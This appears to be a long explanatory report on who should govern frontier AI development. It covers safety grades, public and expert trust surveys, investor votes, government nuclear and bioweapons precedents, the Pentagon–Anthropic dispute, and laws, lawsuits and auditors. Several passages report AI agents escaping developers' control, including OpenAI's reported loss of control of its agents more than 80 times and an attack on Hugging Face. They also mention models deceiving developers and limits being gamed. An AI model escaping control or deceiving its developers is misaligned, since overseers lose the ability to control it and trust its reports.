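For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded eight companies on their public documents and their answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company did better than a D on its plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI that exceeds human abilities.

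The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so its ranking of the companies is more informative than the low grades it gave them. The two companies with mission guardians ranked highest. The guardians may have helped, but the result could equally reflect the founders who chose to have them. The gap between Anthropic and Google, which has no mission guardians, was also small.

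### Before or after exposure

Companies mostly restrained their internal work after someone outside had noticed a problem. OpenAI did not halt training over the message board in May or the loss of control over an internal system in July, but it did after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a problem. Anthropic's pause also came after that disclosure. OpenAI's September pause was an exception because it began with an alarm inside the company, though journalists and officials were watching closely by then.

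AI companies' decisions about releases look better than their decisions about internal tests. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Moonshot weakened Kimi, before any customer had used the models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their own systems. A likely reason is that companies expect customers, rivals and government testers to examine whatever they release, while nobody outside examines an internal test until something escapes from it.

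However, voluntary restraint may not survive competition. In 2022 Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA but held it back, partly to protect its reputation. Anthropic says it also delayed releasing the first version of Claude that year because it did not want to start a race. Both companies made real sacrifices when hardly anyone outside was asking them to. Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and within four months Google and Anthropic had both released chatbots.

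Both good and bad decisions can stay hidden. OpenAI's safety committee twice delayed a model, which the public learned only because the committee's chair had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Other companies may have shelved dangerous models without telling anyone, and other agents may have escaped without anybody noticing.

METR has called for independent investigators to establish why an AI system misbehaved, whether its training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents are known mostly from the company's own account.

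## Surveys: whom the public, experts and investors trust

Most Americans doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly, and even more doubt that their government can regulate it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February and asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 25% answered "some", and 59% answered "not too much" or "none". That 59% was unchanged from August 2024. More respondents, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

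### Companies beside other institutions

Pew's two questions concern different jobs, and a respondent might think that regulating AI is harder than developing it. On 6 May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults whether they trusted various institutions to do the same job, using AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results as net trust, the share who trusted an institution minus the share who did not. AI companies scored −14, well ahead of the federal government at −28. Law enforcement scored −16, but a two-point difference from AI companies doesn't mean much in a survey of this size. Schools and universities scored −3. Respondents had positive net trust only in themselves, their families and their friends. People earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies +11, while those earning less than $50,000 gave them −22.

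The broadest international comparison is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. It asked how much confidence they had in various institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public".

| Institution | Low confidence, advanced economies | Moderate | High | High confidence, emerging economies |
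|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 15% | 35% | 50% | 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 22% | 37% | 41% | 47% |
| Big technology companies | 36% | 34% | 30% | 55% |
| Government | 42% | 32% | 26% | 39% |
| Other commercial organisations | 40% | 37% | 23% | 39% |

People in both groups of countries trusted big technology companies more than their governments, and universities more than either. But no university has the computing power to train a frontier model, so universities are not a realistic alternative at present.

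In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier University of Queensland survey of 17 countries, between 76% and 82% of people had confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI. Governments and companies came last. Respondents apparently distinguished the military from the politicians who direct it. The survey took place in late 2022, before most of them had used a chatbot.

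There is less evidence about international bodies. In the 47-country survey, 76% agreed that international law should regulate AI, compared with 69% for national governments and existing regulators and 65% for the industry itself. People who want international law may still distrust the United Nations or any other body that would write it.

Business does best in the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual poll by a public relations firm. Edelman (2026) interviewed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025, and found that 64% trusted business and 53% trusted government. However, Edelman asked whether business in general would "do what is right", which covers supermarkets as much as AI developers. When it asked specifically about AI companies two years earlier, 53% of people worldwide trusted them. In the United States the figure was 35%, down from 50% five years before,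 according to Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024).

### Experts

Expertise seems to make people more hopeful about AI but hardly more trusting of the companies that build it. Between August and October 2024, Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of these, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%. The two groups also viewed the government similarly, with 53% of experts and 62% of the public having little or no confidence in it.

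Experts at universities were more doubtful about companies than experts who worked for one were. Each group has an interest in its answer, so neither is clearly more reliable. The survey also predates the break-in at Hugging Face by almost two years.

### How the question moves the answer

In a 47-country survey, 30% of people in advanced economies trusted big technology companies with AI, or 64% if "moderate" confidence counts as trust. Gallup's headline figures also combine stronger and weaker trust. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. But only 3% of the 3,007 adults in the earlier survey chose "a lot" (Gallup, 2025).

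Naming a company also changes the result. AI companies as a group scored −14 in Morning Consult's May poll, but ten named AI brands had an average net trust of +8.5 in its separate tracking surveys. The brand question is whether a company will do the right thing, which may make people think of a useful product more than a dangerous one. Many people also have no view of the brands, and 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April 2026.

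The format of a question can affect the answers as much as its wording. Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% chose "too quickly". In Morning Consult's survey, only 31% agreed that AI companies were moving too fast. That statement was one of sixteen criticisms, and people working through a long list probably pass over some they would accept if asked directly. The survey's finding that 31% thought AI companies "prioritize profit over the public good" is therefore likely to be an underestimate. Similarly, 20% in that survey agreed there was a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilisation, but The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These polls used different samples on different dates, so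 how the questions were asked may not explain all of each gap.

### What investors say and do

In Edelman's survey, 42% of people said they were unwilling to invest in companies that do not share their values, but saying so cost them no money. In *The moral preferences of investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) had people bid real money for shares in invented companies. Some companies gave part of their profits to charity, some reduced a payment that a charity would otherwise have received, and some did neither.

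Participants valued each dollar that a company gave to charity, or took from it, at 61 cents. Suppose a company earns $1 a share and has promised 40 cents of it to charity. A buyer who cares only about money will pay up to 60 cents. At the rate Bonnefon and colleagues found, the participants would pay about 84 cents:

0.60 + 0.61 × 0.40 = 0.844.

In a second version, the charity gained or lost money only if the participant bought the share. Bids stayed about the same, although anyone who cared about the charity's income should have changed theirs. The participants seem to have wanted to own a virtuous company more than to bring about a good result. Multiplying the stakes by five made no difference. Recruiting people who said they traded shares online made little difference, though they showed a faint sign of interest in results.

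These results only partly support Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who want shareholders to vote on such questions. A weight of 0.61 on other people's losses is far above the 0.19 at which a shareholder in the earlier example would vote to delay the dangerous launch. But a shareholder who mainly dislikes owning a reckless company can sell his shares instead, and the launch will go ahead. If enough people sold, the company would find it harder to raise money, but Anthropic raised a record sum despite warning investors of existential risks. Participants in the experiment also knew exactly how much good or harm each company did, which no investor knows about a frontier model, and they bid much less than their life savings.

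In votes at real companies, shareholders have shown little support for even mild intervention. Proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6% support in 2026, down from 21.4% two years earlier, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Founders' extra votes lower these figures. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates the result without those votes by assuming that all the ten-vote shares, which insiders hold, were voted against each shareholder proposal.

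| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without the ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11% |
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 96% |

On these estimates, outside shareholders rejected all three AI proposals but almost unanimously demanded more power for themselves, so they are evidently willing to defy the board when their own interests are at stake.

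Their votes on AI may not reflect indifference to safety, though. Alphabet had already created a risk committee, so some shareholders probably thought the audit committee proposal was unnecessary. None of the proposals asked Alphabet to delay a model or accept lower profits, so the votes don't show whether shareholders would accept either. Social and environmental proposals on other subjects also do badly. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that no environmental proposal won a majority at any company in 2025 or 2026. Fund managers also cast many of these votes on behalf of savers without asking them what they want.

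### Opinions about trust and evidence of trustworthiness

People can judge whether a company deserves trust only as well as their information allows. In 1984, DuPont's neighbours did not know that the company was contaminating their water, and a poll that year would have measured its reputation rather than its conduct. Distrust can be just as uninformed, so the 59% figure in Pew's survey does not prove that AI companies are irresponsible.

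People's answers about whom they trust also depend on things unrelated to how the institution behaves. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. This reversed the pattern from 2024, before the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. In China, where criticising the government can be dangerous, most respondents to the 47-country survey said they had confidence in their government's use of AI. Some no doubt meant it, but the survey gives no way to tell them from people who were being careful.

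### Consent

Surveys are better evidence of whether the people exposed to a risk accept how others decide about it. Even if an AI company made every release decision as wisely and impartially as anyone could, people outside the company would still face a risk they had not agreed to and could do nothing about. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. By the same reasoning, good conduct does not give a company the right to decide for everyone else. Mission guardians do not solve this problem either. Anthropic's trustees may be more impartial than its shareholders, but they elect one another.

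The polls suggest that most Americans have not accepted private control in this sense. Only 2% told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control. But they object mainly to companies deciding alone, and do not want to exclude them. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 54% said the technology industry had a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that people wanted companies and government to manage AI together, and that very few wanted to stop it completely.

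Taken literally, a requirement of consent would forbid almost everything. Every driver puts strangers at some risk, and nobody could drive if each of them had a veto. Robert Nozick also denied, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that being affected by a decision entitles a person to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but none of them gets a vote. His example works because the choice is hers to make, whereas people disagree about whether a company may expose strangers to a chance of death. Societies normally settle such questions through laws, as they do for driving.

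Customers can leave a company they distrust, and defenders of private control can argue that this, along with voting, already gives the public a say. But Pew found that 51% of American adults do not use chatbots, so they have no business to withdraw, though a catastrophe would affect them as much as anyone. Using a product also does not imply approval of how its maker handles danger. Morning Consult's measure of trust in AI brands fell between October 2025 and April 2026 while chatbot use kept rising.

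The reply is more convincing for voters and legislators. A legislature can license AI companies, limit them or close them, and if it knowingly leaves a decision to them, it has arguably consented on the public's behalf. But inaction may also result from lobbying or deadlock. Few Americans in the AP poll thought either main party had an advantage in handling AI, so a voter who wants more caution may not know whom to choose. People in other countries cannot vote in American elections, so the argument from consent is as awkward for an American regulator as for an American company.

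Voters and legislators also cannot consent to a risk they do not know about, and much of what they would need to know is in test results and incident reports that AI companies can withhold.

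## Governments as the alternative and as the check

Anyone who does not trust AI companies to decide how much danger is acceptable has to say who should decide instead. The usual answer is the government, which could build AI itself or supervise the companies that do. Governments have managed several technologies capable of killing very large numbers of people, so their record can be compared with DuPont's and OpenAI's.

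### Dangerous technology in public hands

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices in the atmosphere over Nevada. The federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both ran the tests and was responsible for protecting people from them. In May 1953 one test dropped heavy fallout on St George, Utah. Thousands of sheep died in the region that spring, and the AEC blamed malnutrition. In a 1957 booklet, it told residents, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

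The Atomic Energy Commission warned Kodak and other film manufacturers where fallout was likely to land, because it fogged their film, but did not warn parents that radioactive iodine from the fallout was collecting in milk. A 1999 review by the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council estimated the number of resulting thyroid cancers at 11,000 to 212,000, most of them treatable.

DuPont's neighbours eventually won hundreds of millions of dollars in court, but people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests won no damages. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn ten of them. An appeals court reversed him three years later, citing an exception that shields the government's policy decisions from lawsuits. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered $50,000 to downwinders who had developed certain cancers.

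The Soviet state designed, built and ran the reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine. State engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods to stop a reactor of this type could briefly raise its power, but they did not fix the fault or make sure operators understood it. On 26 April 1986 the operators broke several rules during a test and then pressed the shutdown button, and the reactor exploded. Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. They told the public nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Thousands of people who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer.

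The Soviet biological weapons programme involved more deliberate deception. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some Western scientists found the story plausible until the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited in 1992. They showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

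These officials had no shareholders, but they hid dangers to protect a weapons programme, the reputation of the state or their own careers, and they could use secrecy laws and a police force, which DuPont lacked. These cases are as unrepresentative as the corporate archives, though, because they too are famous for going wrong. In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, a bigger sacrifice than most of the corporate ones. The US Navy has run reactors since the 1950s without a known reactor accident. Public ownership evidently does not determine how carefully people behave, and the slightly worse record of public power plants than private ones on clean-air rules also suggests this.

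The AEC's conflict of interest is easier to correct than its secrecy. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave the job of supervising civilian reactors to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does not promote nuclear power. A government that built its own AI would need a similar separation, and would find it hard to maintain if the project were a military secret.

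### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, openly disagreed about a safety limit, and the company was more cautious. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Claude's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

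The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

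On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits, which treated it as essential to national security even though the first threat treated it as a danger. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

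The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but found almost nothing to support the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, whose author wrote to Amodei a day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

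The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The law in that case also covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority decided that such manipulation need not be malicious. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that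 "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law describes (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Her reading seems better, because a saboteur hides what he is doing, whereas Anthropic had put its limits in the contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority's reasoning might also cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The September ruling stands unless the court agrees to a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels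 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The refusal is among the best evidence that a company with investors will give up money for a principle. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It did not reverse its decision, even though it was preparing to sell shares that year. It may not have expected so severe a punishment, but it knew of the threat before the deadline and still refused.

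Anthropic's refusal did much less to restrain the military. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Only a law can prevent the military from using AI in a way that one company refuses to support but its rivals will.

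The government's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the military cannot plan operations around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters chose the president but had no say in choosing Amodei. That argument justifies buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do, but not trying to ruin the company. Here the state used its power to demand less caution than the company wanted, whereas people who want the state to restrain AI companies usually assume it will want more.

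### A public AI project

Some people want governments to go beyond supervision and build the most capable AI themselves. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Others want an international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI.

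A single project would have no competitor to beat, so it could spend a year on testing without losing customers. It would answer to public authorities instead of investors, and it could use a state's resources to protect its models from theft. If it were truly international, people outside the United States would also have some say over a risk they already bear.

A national project would end the race between American companies but not the one with China. In the simplest version of the race model, safety falls as the product of the number of teams and their enmity rises. Replacing five companies with two states therefore does not improve safety if the states mind losing to each other two and a half times as much as the companies did. They would probably mind a great deal more. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would regard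 an American Manhattan Project as a bid for domination and might sabotage it.

The other main objection is concentrated power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the companies would remove the checks that several developers and a separate government now place on one another. Whoever controlled the project might also control a large workforce of AIs that never resigned or leaked. The dispute over Claude could not have happened inside such a project, because Hegseth or another official would have set the rules. Secrecy would add to the problem, since the AEC's history shows that even a democracy with a free press can keep a danger from its citizens for a long time.

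These objections are weaker against an international project with open membership and outside inspectors, but governments show little sign of creating one. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026). Two months later Trump told the United Nations that the United States would completely reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

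### Laws, lawsuits and auditors

Private companies will therefore probably keep building frontier AI for now, and governments can at most supervise them. California passed the first American law on frontier developers, SB 53, in 2025. The European Union's AI Act addresses similar issues, and in July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act.

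| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Those trained with more than 10^25, and others the European Commission selects |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and protect whistleblowers | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
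| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fine is the only one large enough to affect a rich company's decisions. For Meta, a fine of 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act.

California's law also has gaps in what it covers. It counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under a narrower provision on models that deceive their developers. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations, the law's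 threshold. Legislators chose computing power because it is easy to measure, but developers are learning to build more capable models with less of it.

California relied on much older laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put people at risk by testing dangerous models without enough monitoring. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI itself reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

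The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the state also wants the company to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order could force it to change how it tests models. Such an order would involve a judge in decisions about internal testing, where the companies' own restraint has been weakest.

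California has a large financial interest in the AI industry. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital for AI and related industries in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence of independence. However, much of the evidence in the case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, so other companies may decide to look less hard for incidents or write less down, as DuPont's lawyer once advised. American aviation addresses this problem by shielding pilots from most penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

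The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has opened its own investigation. In October it demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The questions are reasonable after AI agents escaped during the summer. But the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the investigation is enforcement or retaliation, though OpenAI's inclusion is some evidence against retaliation.

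Lawsuits and subpoenas mostly come after the damage. Twenty-two scientists and experts called in September 2026 for auditors inside AI companies, so that governments would know about problems as they developed. Their paper, published by the University of Cambridge, concerns the possibility that AI will take over AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, the share of the company's research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

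InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes the proposals in the most detail. Companies would have to admit auditors and report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and where they rely on AI for important research decisions. Governments would be able to limit the pace of improvement and stop dangerous experiments. Such rules could delay the companies' own models, so support for them means more than a general warning. Senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the paper, but they did so in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their employers.

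### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Government auditors would need expertise that is concentrated in the companies they audit. American nuclear operators faced a similar difficulty after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Every couple of years a team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn how they compare with their peers at a private annual meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

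The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why competitors submitted to this. Another serious accident anywhere might have led the government to close every plant in the country, so each operator had a selfish interest in the others' safety. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, although the NRC had also become stricter and operators had gained experience.

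Peer pressure was not enough on its own. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. The letter was effective because the regulator had already closed the plant and would decide when it could reopen.

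Even together, the two bodies missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the agency's own inspector general found that it had done so largely to save the owner money.

AI companies have some of the same motives. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, but it does not inspect or grade its members. A closer copy of INPO would be harder to run in AI than in nuclear power. Most nuclear operators in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could let another company's engineers see everything without losing customers. An OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic would learn secrets worth billions. Independent inspectors could solve that problem, but AI companies also lack a regulator with the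 power to close them. Without one, a company could ignore a bad grade, as Peach Bottom's owner did for years.

### Money against rules

Companies can prevent such a regulator from being created. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and mostly requires what the company was already doing.

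Since then the industry has put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. These sums could decide many races, but $125 million is only about 0.1% of what Anthropic raised when it went public.

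Spending in favour of regulation can also be self-interested. Huxiu notes that strict rules raise the cost of entering the industry and so protect the largest companies. But a rule that suits a company can also protect the public, as the limits on CFCs that DuPont supported did. Voters should judge a rule by what it would do, regardless of who pays for the campaign.

Lobbyists also benefit from the number of governments involved. Strine argues that companies have played rich countries off against one another over taxes and workers' rights, and that dangerous AI will be dangerous everywhere, no matter where it is developed. Within the United States, an industry that loses in California can ask the federal government to override the state. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission began considering whether it could set aside state AI laws, and 24 attorneys general objected, according to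 *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

If governments will not set limits, the companies could try to agree on some themselves, but antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A professional society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and defended the ban on the grounds that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition is itself harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

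Antitrust law is strict for good reason. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution, under an arrangement they had presented as joint research. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could likewise use an agreement presented as a safety measure to slow safety work or raise prices.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks weak if it rests on public statements alone, because several people can favour the same policy without agreeing to carry it out. Antitrust law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. But the suit may still deter companies from talking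 privately about safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers set limits on how far their models could exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This would come closer to a real agreement. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

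Any such limit needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model might give each a probability of one in four, for a perplexity of 4. A limit would set how far a company could lower perplexity before it had to demonstrate stronger safeguards.

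Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for completing tasks. A model can become much better at hacking this way without predicting text any better, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models grew more dangerous. Kaplan expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A combination of measures would be harder to game but would give companies more to dispute.

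Under a voluntary limit, competitors would also be promising one another not to sell better products, which would give the subscribers' lawyers the agreement they now lack. The companies could avoid this by asking Congress to impose the limit. They could also use the Defense Production Act, which already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic drop its limits.
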